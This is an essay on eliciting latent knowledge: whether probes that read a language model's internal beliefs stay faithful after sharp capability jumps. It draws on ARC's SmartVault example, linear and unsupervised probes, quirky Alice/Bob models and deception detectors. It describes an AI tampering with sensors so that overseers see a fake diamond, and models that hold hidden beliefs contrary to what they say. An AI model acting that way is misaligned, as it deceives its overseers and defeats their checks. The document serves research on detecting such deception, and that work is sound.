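# Whether latent-knowledge reporters stay faithful through sharp capability jumps

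## What a latent-knowledge reporter is and why a capability jump might break it

A latent-knowledge reporter is a probe or trained module that reads an AI model's internal state and answers questions about what the model takes to be true. Researchers want one because a model's output can differ from what it internally represents as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that a language model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and that a chatbot rewarded for engagement may produce compelling but false text. Neither failure means that the model lacks the right information. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives an example of a better model giving a worse answer. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, an early language model answers that the mirror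 is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. The advanced model might well call this a superstition if asked about it directly, but it answers this way because its training rewards continuing text the way people do.

Researchers can test a reporter only on questions whose answers they already know, but they most want to use it on models too capable for humans to check. So a reporter that passed its tests on a weaker model has to keep working after the model becomes much more capable, possibly quickly and possibly with different internal concepts. Whether it would is open and disputed.

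### The SmartVault

The standard illustration is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from theft. It comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a December 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them.

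The core of that system is a predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to copy their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video gets a high rating from that model.

Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the raters can judge them only by the video. Suppose one plan stops the thief, while another tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and lets the thief walk out. Both videos show a diamond on its pedestal and get the same rating, so the search won't favor the first plan.

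The predictor, however, has to treat the two plans differently in its calculation. To forecast footage of an undisturbed diamond while a thief carries the real one away, it must represent somewhere that the lens is covered. If it didn't account for the photograph, it would forecast footage of a theft and an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues therefore say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, even though its output doesn't show it. They call the task of extracting such facts "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

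The owner could also install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think that is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat any set of sensors, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard against the vault's own AI is in an unstable position. If someone could ask whether the video shows what is really happening, and trust the answer, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

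### Two reporters with the same score

The reporter answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" In ARC's setup, it is a second output "head" on the predictor's network, so it shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening.

Training a reporter requires labelled examples, and people can label only what they understand. The obvious plan is therefore to let a weak AI operate the vault. When a weak AI tampers with a sensor, it does so clumsily and the raters notice, so their labels are reliable. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer honestly in the hard ones.

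To show how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a graph in which nodes stand for facts and arrows show which facts depend on which. The two graphs can represent the same world with different nodes. The predictor might have a node for the contents of every point in space, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". ARC described the core difficulty of ELK as learning to map between two such models.

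A direct translator does this mapping. It goes through the predictor's nodes, finds the diamond, and sets the human's node to match. A human simulator ignores nearly everything the predictor has worked out. It takes only the actions and the video, runs the human's own reasoning on them, and returns whatever a person would conclude. Here is how each would answer the question of whether the diamond is in the room:

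| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief covers the lens so clumsily that viewers notice, then takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond behind a flawless fake image | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

A weak AI produces only cases like those in the first three rows. The two reporters give the same answers in those cases and get the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce), so the data don't push gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, toward either one. Labeling mistakes can favor the human simulator. If a flawless fake is labeled "yes" in the training set, training penalizes the direct translator for its correct answer and rewards the human simulator for copying the error.

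A reporter is faithful when its answers match what the predictor believes, even if those beliefs are wrong. If a thief fools the predictor as well, a direct translator is still faithful when it falsely answers that the diamond is safe.

In the SmartVault, a reporter with a perfect record can start giving wrong answers even if the predictor doesn't change, because cleverer plans begin to produce cases like the last row. A predictor that is growing more capable adds a second difficulty, because the internal state the reporter learned to read may change.

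### Linear probes

ARC's reporter is a thought experiment. Most of the reporters that researchers build are much simpler, and the most common is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached small classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which take readings in many places without altering what they measure. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell applied the technique to the truthfulness of language models in 2023.

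When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activation vector h. A probe turns that vector into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each number in h by the corresponding weight in the list w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function then converts the total to a number p between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. If the probe was trained on statements labeled true or false, researchers read p as the probability that a statement is true and count anything above 0.5 as "true".

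Training starts from statements whose truth is not in doubt, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (label y = 1) and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" (y = 0). The researcher runs each one through the model, records h, and chooses the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

The first part grows when the probe is confidently wrong about any of the N statements. The second penalizes large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The language model's own weights stay fixed. This version of the objective comes from *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), where the labels mark sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Only the labels distinguish a truth probe from a grammar probe, and either one will learn whatever feature of the activations best reproduces its labels.

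The researcher must also choose which token and layer to read h from. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, took h from the last token of each statement, its full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. They trained a separate probe at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the open model they examined most closely, h contains 4,096 numbers, so w is a direction in 4,096-dimensional space. They call it the truth direction. True statements lie further along it than false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, instead found such a direction by subtracting the average activation of false statements from the average for true ones, partly because the fitting procedure above can tilt w away from the truth direction when another feature overlaps with it.

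Burns and colleagues used no labels. They paired each statement with its negation and searched for a direction along which the two probabilities add up to one and neither stays near 0.5. This does not by itself rule out a human simulator, because the beliefs a human would form also mostly obey the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Poulis and colleagues found a small, real case of two rules that agree in training and disagree later. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities and tested them on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"). Probes on layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on affirmative sentences but ranked the negated ones almost exactly backwards, because they had picked up a feature that correlates positively with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively in negated ones. Probes on the middle layers handled both. The researchers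 could see the failure because they knew which sentences were true. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), who used probes to work on ARC's problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, say its main difficulty is finding patterns that generalize to questions whose answers nobody can verify.

### Looking for the worst case

ARC worked on the problem mostly without experiments. Christiano and colleagues describe their approach as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world, including how the predictor works inside, in which that strategy would produce a bad reporter. The builder may argue that the breaker's description is incoherent, but if that fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

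The breaker wins only if the model understands the question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer despite knowing better. The breaker does not have to show that this failure is likely. Christiano's essay *My research methodology* applies the same standard to training on human feedback. He considers one kind of disaster from such training "far from certain", but it is plausible enough that he keeps looking for another algorithm.

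The human simulator is the breaker's first successful counterexample. The builder might respond by having a skilled human operate the vault, try to fool the other humans, and supply the labels. The operator knows that she tampered with the camera even when no observer could tell, so a reporter that imitates the observers now scores worse. The breaker then proposes a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts. It checks for every software vulnerability the operator might have thought of, and it scores perfectly. It fails only later, when the vault's AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows.

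Another strategy is to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator only has to look things up, so a preference for simple reporters ought to favour the translator. The breaker responds by enlarging the predictor. Translation can become more complicated as the predictor's model of the world grows, while the human model stays the same size, so the simulator can eventually become the simpler of the two. The same penalty could therefore select the right reporter on a small predictor and the wrong one on a large predictor.

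ARC set the bar this high because Christiano and colleagues feared that a strategy that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, before anyone had time to develop another. They expected rapid progress to make this much worse. By their standard, ELK was unsolved. When ARC invited outside proposals in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it wrote that it could describe a situation in which each training strategy it had thought of would fail, though such situations "may or may not come up in practice". These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but only experiments can show how often trained networks resemble those in the breaker's stories.

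### Frozen and updated reporters

A capability jump is a large increase in what a model can do over a short stretch of training, deployment or model releases. The term doesn't imply that the model's concepts also change.

The sharp left turn is a more specific and more pessimistic scenario. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that AI systems will at some point start working very well in domains far beyond their training, and that the alignment their developers had observed until then will not carry over. He does not mean recursive self-improvement, and notes that humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. The prediction remains contested. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite argument, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities do.

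For reporters, the question takes two forms. The first is whether a frozen reporter, one left unchanged while the predictor changes, stays faithful. A frozen probe is a fixed list of weights fitted to one layer of one network. It can't be applied to a new model whose activation vectors have a different length, so for probes this form of the question arises mainly when developers train the same network further or fine-tune it. The activations may then keep their old meanings, or they may shift so that the probe's direction represents something else. The model may also reorganize its concepts so thoroughly that no simple counterpart of the old direction remains. ARC calls a gap between the model's concepts and ours an ontology mismatch. Even if nothing shifts, the reporter can be faithful only if it was a direct translator from the start, because a human simulator would keep reporting what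 people would believe.

The other form concerns an updated reporter, which developers retrain or adapt as the predictor changes. Retraining can repair a probe whose direction has drifted, but it needs fresh evidence about what is true. People can still label only what they can judge, so each round of retraining on their labels could again produce either kind of reporter. A capability jump may also change the predictor a lot between updates, which weakens any hope that a direct translator will remain one because each change is small. Soares doubted both forms. He argued that a reporter that falls behind the model can no longer read it, while one that keeps pace must go through a sharp left turn of its own, and nothing yet guarantees that it will still report accurately afterwards.

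## What it means for a reporter to track a model's beliefs

A reporter is accurate if its answers match the world, and faithful if they match what the model believes. It can also agree with what the model says. On easy questions a reporter usually does all three, so people tend to confuse these properties. But a reporter can't be both accurate and faithful when the model is mistaken, and it can't match both the model's belief and its output when the two differ.

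Take the true statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and suppose that a language model and its reporter each judge it true or false:

| Model believes | Model says | Reporter answers | The reporter is |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | True | Accurate only |
| False | True | False | Faithful only |
| True | False | False | In agreement with the output only |

In the first row, the model shares the common mistaken belief that Sydney is Australia's capital, and says so. The reporter tracks something other than the model's belief, perhaps how official the sentence sounds, and is right by luck. In the second row, the same mistaken model tries to deceive a user and accidentally tells the truth. In the third, the model knows the answer but is playing a tourist who gets capitals wrong, and the reporter has learned to predict the model's next words.

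A researcher who checked these reporters against an atlas would pass the one that was right by luck and fail the one that faithfully reported the model's mistaken belief. Researchers mostly test reporters against known facts like these because they have no list of the model's beliefs to use instead. This is reasonable as long as they only ask questions that the model almost certainly gets right.

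### How well output reveals belief

How far a model's words depart from its beliefs is partly an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which condition in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They asked the model 16 questions about each case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. They fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, had to account for all 16 answers.

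When the researchers inferred the hidden number from some of the most capable models' answers and used it to predict the rest, it ranked cases correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed more confidence before acting when the same choice was worded as a bet. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the hidden number's predictive power, so what a strong model says is usually a good guide to what it will do. But if a model faked a belief in all 16 answers, the method would credit it with that belief.

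Smolin and Wilder look only at behavior. This fits a functional view of belief, in which a model believes whatever best explains what it does. In a representational view, the model must also have some internal structure that reflects what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the functional view, and raises the possibility that a model could be accurately described as having beliefs without any easily accessible internal representation of them, which would leave a probe with nothing simple to read.

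According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a model's beliefs also change easily with context, and models readily take the description of a situation as a cue to play a role. Smolin and Wilder found something similar when they had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had produced. A reporter therefore has to track what the model takes to be true at that moment, and a changed reading doesn't prove that the reporter has failed.

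### When a wrong answer counts as a failure

Since nobody can look up what a model believes, an accusation of unfaithfulness is hard to prove. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by arguing only about clear cases. In their game an answer counts as a failure, and the breaker wins, only if it meets three conditions:

1. The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
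2. The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question usually concerns something concrete that people easily understand, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the situation isn't a border case.
3. The model knows that the answer is wrong. This is clearest when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

The third condition is the hardest to check, and Christiano and colleagues describe two further signs of it. Some feature of the model's computation should correlate robustly with the fact, and that correlation should be part of why the model's loss is low. The SmartVault's predictor shows both signs when it tracks the photograph over the lens. They don't offer these signs as a definition of knowledge and don't expect a formal definition until someone solves the problem. Until then they rely on human judgment, which they think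 is good enough because the training methods proposed so far fail in cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew the correct answer.

By this standard, a reporter can be unfaithful without failing. The lucky reporter in the Canberra example misreports the model's belief but still gives the correct answer.

### What a belief inside a model would have to be like

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions that a model's internal representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

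Accuracy applies only to statements on which the model should have true beliefs, such as settled facts that appear throughout its training data. True beliefs ought to help explain why the model performs well. But accuracy alone can't identify a belief, because the true statements on any list of settled facts are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, and a probe could be tracking any of these properties.

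Coherence means that the readings follow the rules of logic and probability, and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check this even when they don't know the answer. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings are incoherent if "even" and "odd" both come out as likely. Like the label-free search of Burns and colleagues, though, coherence can't rule out a human simulator by itself.

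Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. If it holds, researchers can validate a probe on subjects they know and apply it to others.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when it works out what to output. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with a model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers pushed the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and the model switched from the umbrella to the newspaper, that would be evidence of use. Such tests are hard to design in general, because behavior depends on goals as well as beliefs. True beliefs help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two will act on them differently.

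All four conditions describe a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein considered whether beliefs should also stay stable over time, but hesitated to require this while training is still changing the weights. A representation that met every condition before a capability jump therefore has to meet them again afterwards.

A capability jump is unlikely to make the model's own beliefs less accurate or less coherent. A more capable model should get more settled facts right, and among the models Smolin and Wilder tested, the more capable ones were also more coherent. A frozen probe may become less accurate and less coherent after a jump, but researchers would notice because they can check it with statements they already have.

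Uniformity is more at risk. Suppose the model masters a new area of chemistry during the jump and stores its conclusions there in a different form. The old decoding method would still work on cities and numbers but fail on the new chemistry, where people have no known answers to check it against. Use could also fail unnoticed. The model might keep computing the old representation because it helps predict what people write, while basing its decisions on a newer, finer-grained one. A probe on the old representation would still score well, so researchers could discover the change only by repeating the intervention.

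### The objection that any reading will fit

All of this assumes that there is a right way to read the model's internal states. A skeptic can reply that, whatever answers a trainer gives, some interpretation of the network makes them true. Suppose the trainer labels four runs of the vault yes, no, no, yes, and the network is in a different state each time. A rule that assigns each state its label fits perfectly. If the trainer mislabeled the last run, a slightly different rule would fit the wrong label just as well. N distinct states can be read as yes or no in 2^N ways, one of which matches any given set of labels. More generally, any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. The labels alone don't determine which interpretation links the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of the diamond.

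*ELK Thought Dump* raises a similar difficulty in asking how Alice could judge whether Bob's beliefs are true. She has to find a correspondence between his beliefs and her own, and most of the puzzle is what "correspondence" means. Bob can at least tell her when she has misunderstood him.

Smolin and Wilder had to deal with the behavioral form of the objection. A single real number can encode any behavior at all if nothing limits the function that decodes it. They therefore required the chance of each yes-or-no decision to follow a rigid formula:

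logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

Here z is the degree of belief, a = 1 means the model takes the action, and logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). The constants α and β can differ between questions, but a stronger belief must always make the action more likely. The success of one number in predicting so many answers is informative only because of this restriction.

The use condition offers another reply. An arbitrary rule fits the four states the network was in, but it gives no reason to expect any particular effect from editing a state. Editing a real representation of the diamond should have specific effects. If researchers edited the predictor to represent the diamond as gone, it should forecast an empty pedestal when the lens is clear, but its forecast should stay the same when a photograph covers the lens.

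Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that this reply works only if something limits how the researcher may read the network. They studied causal abstraction, a formal method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher picks an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, which converts the network's activations into new variables. Some of these stand for steps in the algorithm. The test then goes as follows:

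1. Run the network on one input and convert its activations with φ.
2. Replace the variables for one step of the algorithm with the values they have on a second input.
3. Convert everything back with the inverse of φ and let the network finish its computation.
4. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

This is a demanding version of the use test, since the variables must have exactly the effects that the algorithm predicts. Yet Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted φ can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained maps on language models with random weights, using the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The maps passed the test 100 per cent of the time. Since the models had learned nothing, the structure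 must have come from the maps.

Requiring φ to be linear removes the problem. But there is evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They did find that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training went on. This suggests using a random network as a practical control. If a simple map finds a representation in a trained network, but an equally simple one can't find it in a random network, the result depends partly on what the trained network learned.

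The use condition is therefore a good answer to the skeptic for linear probes, but a much weaker one for the large, flexible reporters that ARC had in mind. If honest translation becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, as ARC feared, developers will need a more flexible reporter after a capability jump, and the added flexibility will make a passed test even less convincing.

A linear probe that tracks a model's estimate of what people believe could also pass a use test built from true-or-false questions. A model trained to imitate people relies on this estimate when it writes, so editing it would change the model's answers. The estimate would be less likely to pass the vault test, because the footage depends on where the diamond is and what covers the lens, regardless of what viewers think. Use tests are most informative on tasks where knowing what people believe doesn't help.

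### What a jump can do to the belief and the reporter

Suppose a reporter has answered questions about the diamond correctly up to now, and then the predictor becomes much more capable.

The belief may survive but move to a different direction or layer, where a frozen probe misses it. This is a failure of the reporter, because the model still contains an answer to the question. Developers will usually know to retrain the probe, because it starts getting easy questions wrong.

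Alternatively, the model may keep the belief while the reporter tracks something that used to correlate with it, as a human simulator tracks what a viewer would conclude. The reporter may have done this from the start. This is also a failure of the reporter, and a clear one by ARC's three conditions. It is more dangerous than a belief that has moved, because the reporter's scores on easy questions don't fall.

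In other cases the human concept no longer has a clear counterpart in the model. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, questioning an AI that models disease in terms of viruses. The researchers wouldn't accept a wrong answer about miasma as a convincing counterexample, because the concept is too vague for the answer to be unambiguously wrong. The problem here is with the question, since a reporter can't misreport a belief that the model doesn't have.

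Even when a concept is vague, some answers about it are wrong. If ten people fall ill after a party because of a virus, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to answer that miasma was present, since the virus produces the pattern people call miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests, the answer should be no. They also imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. It should still answer yes when someone asks whether this is the chair that was here a minute ago. If somebody has replaced the chair with a copy, it would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. People can often repair a question by asking what caused the things they observe. For example, whether a chair rebuilt piece by piece is "the same chair" may be a bad question, but they can still ask why it looks the same.

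The model may also know things that people could not think to ask about. Christiano and colleagues accept this and ask only for honest answers to questions that people already understand. They think there is a good chance that such answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

A belief that has moved can be hard to tell apart from a concept that has disappeared, because in both cases the old probe fails and a new linear probe may find nothing that meets the conditions for a belief. The model may be storing the belief in a form that linear probes can't read, or it may have no such belief. Developers could try increasingly flexible reporters until one fits their labels, but Sutter and colleagues' work with random networks suggests that a flexible enough reporter may fit them whether or not the model has the belief.

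## What validation on easy cases shows about hard ones

Developers would have to trust a reporter on cases its tests don't cover even if the predictor never changed. A capability jump makes this harder, but the value of a good test score is easiest to judge in a single fixed model.

### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose a reporter answers 3,000 test questions without a mistake. If its true error rate on such questions is p, and each question is an independent draw from the same pool, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

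p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If the reporter answers 3,000 independent test questions without an error, the developers can be 95 per cent confident that it gets at most about one such question in 1,000 wrong. If the test instead consists of 300 facts, each in ten paraphrases that the reporter gets right or wrong together, it contains only 300 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 1 per cent. The developers must also keep the test questions out of the training data and out of decisions such as which layer to read.

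The bound covers only the kind of question in the test. If the 3,000 questions come from runs of the SmartVault that viewers understood correctly, a direct translator and a human simulator both get a perfect score. By Bayes' rule, a test result changes the odds between two explanations only if one of them made the result more likely:

odds after the test = odds before × P(perfect score | translator) / P(perfect score | simulator)

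Both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. Someone who thought the two reporters equally likely before the test should still think so afterwards, and no number of further questions of the same kind would change that. The test does eliminate reporters that are bad at the task.

Suppose 5 per cent of the plans the vault evaluates in actual use would produce a flawless fake image. The reporter's overall error rate is then 0.95a + 0.05b, where a is its error rate on ordinary plans and b is its error rate on fakes. The test limits a to about 0.001 but does not limit b, so the overall rate could be as high as about 5.1 per cent. Nearly all of those errors would be on plans that lose the diamond. If the vault also searches for plans the reporter rates as safe, it may pick fakes far more than 5 per cent of the time.

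A few test cases that a human simulator would fail would be more informative than thousands that it would pass. Suppose developers had 60 runs in which they knew a thief had taken the diamond, but no viewer could tell. A human simulator would fail all 60. A reporter that passed them all couldn't be a human simulator, and its error rate on runs like these would be below 5 per cent with the same confidence. Such runs are hard to get, so researchers build models designed to give wrong answers to questions whose true answers the researchers know.

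### Alice and Bob

The "quirky" language models of Mallen and colleagues are the best-known example. The researchers fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". They used 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and gave Bob a different rule for each set. For addition problems, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 34 + 25 = 59 and accepts 34 + 25 = 69. When asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, he says yes if it is in the Eastern Hemisphere. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he bases his answer on whether the second contains a word like "not" or "never".

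Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, producing 96 quirky models. They ranked the questions in each set by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or the population of a city. The easiest quarter represented questions people can check, and the hardest quarter represented questions they can't.

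In the main experiment, linear probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and applied to Bob's hard ones. The probes' training data included no hard questions and no prompts with Bob in them. The model was trained to answer Alice's questions truthfully, so a probe that tracked the truth and one that tracked what the model would say would fit the training labels equally well, but they would give different answers on Bob's questions.

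The researchers measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards scores 0. Since the models don't know every hard answer, even a faithful probe would fall short of 1. So Mallen and colleagues put the result on a scale between a floor and a ceiling:

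share of the gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts sets the ceiling, scoring 0.87 on average. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts sets the floor at 0.53. The best method was logistic regression on the activations that follow each of the two possible answers. It scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, recovering 75 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89 per cent when the researchers trained and tested on questions of all difficulties, so that only the name changed between training and testing.

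Results for individual question sets varied widely around the averages. The best method recovered 92 per cent of the gap for the hemisphere questions and for judging the tone of product reviews, but only 40 per cent for a set of science questions. In the sets about state capitals and book authors, the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so the floor and ceiling were too close together for the share recovered to mean much.

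The choice of layer had a large effect. Probes on the middle layers mostly kept reporting the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answers. Scores on Alice's easy questions did little to predict this, since some supervised probes that did well there transferred well and others badly. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer at which the probe's advantage over guessing on the easy questions reaches 95 per cent of the best layer's. A developer could apply this rule without labels for hard questions. But the researchers proposed it partly because they had seen which layers transferred, so its success on these models is weaker evidence than success on new ones would be.

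The researchers also tried the more modest task of flagging untrustworthy answers. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and measured how far each new case lay from that distribution. For the better probing methods, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of about 0.95, although the researchers had given the detector no examples of untruthful behavior.

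### What planted errors leave untested

These experiments show that a probe trained only on easy, truthful cases can keep reporting the truth when the model's output is false. But the task was easier than the one a developer would face. Alice's fine-tuning data included correct labels for hard questions, so training rewarded the models for representing the truth on the same kind of question later used to test the probes. Nobody could supply those labels for questions beyond human ability.

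Bob's mistakes in the five arithmetic sets also help the probes. To see that the first digit of a sum is one too high, a model more or less has to work out the correct sum, so finding that sum in its activations is unsurprising. This can't explain the whole result, because the probes also did very well on Bob's hemisphere rule, and a model doesn't need a city's latitude to apply that rule.

Most of the experiments also used one fixed wording for each set of questions. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording for one model, Mistral 7B, the average recovery across all their methods fell from 63 to 41 per cent. Recovery for the best method fell much less, from 87 to 83 per cent.

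Mallen and colleagues point out the most important case their experiments omit: a model might always answer by a method that doesn't track the truth but gives wrong answers only where people can't check. In their experiments, Bob's name switches a quirky model from one way of answering to another, and the probe's training examples all come from the truthful one. In the omitted case, the model uses the same untruthful method throughout, and that method gives the right answer to every question that people can label. A probe trained on those labels could therefore fit the method's output as easily as it could fit the truth.

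Other work suggests that success on one kind of planted falsehood is a poor guide to success on another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compares lies induced by a prompt with lies instilled by training. For the trained lies, Cooney built 13 reasoning models that hold hidden beliefs contrary to what they say. These beliefs appear in the models' chain of thought (the reasoning they write before answering) and carry over to held-out tasks. Two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities all did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. A judge that read the chain of thought still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, but Cooney had verified the hidden beliefs by reading the chain of thought, which favors that judge.

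### Searching for truth without labels

If labels are the weak point, one response is to do without them. The label-free search of Burns and colleagues is called contrast-consistent search (CCS). For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they ran the model once with "Yes" added and once with "No" added, and recorded the activations each time. They subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that a probe couldn't simply read off the last word. Then they looked for the linear probe with the lowest average value of

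[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻ is the same for the "No" version. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could get a perfect score by always answering 0.5. A probe that returns 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025, one that returns 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25, and one that returns 0.9 for both has a loss of 1.45.

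Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ doesn't change the loss, so CCS finds a direction without determining which end means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the known answers and kept the better one. On average, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels.

Burns and colleagues also tested CCS with misleading prompts, which put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of each new question. These prompts lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. CCS stayed accurate when it read the encoder, the part of the network that processes the question, scoring 83.8 per cent compared with 82.1 before. When it read the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent. Probes close to the output tended to follow the output, as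 they did in the quirky models.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the two conditions in the loss, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a language model other than truth would. For example, let h be 1 for questions that contain the letter k and 0 for the rest. If a probe returns p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0. The loss is therefore 0, its lowest possible value, even though the probe's outputs show only which questions contain a k.

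The proof leaves open whether a linear probe could represent such a property and whether training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They took prompts about whether a film review was positive and added "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the end of the rest. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of its probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

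In another experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. It showed her naming the topics of short texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on the other 13 topics. A developer who could check only those 13 topics would have approved these probes. Two simpler unsupervised methods were less affected.

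These probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the experiment with her stated opinion, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the proposed answer repeats the word she used. Either way, CCS had found whatever feature was most prominent after the subtraction step. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the same hidden assumption, that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is gone, and this may be wrong. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) also found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth.

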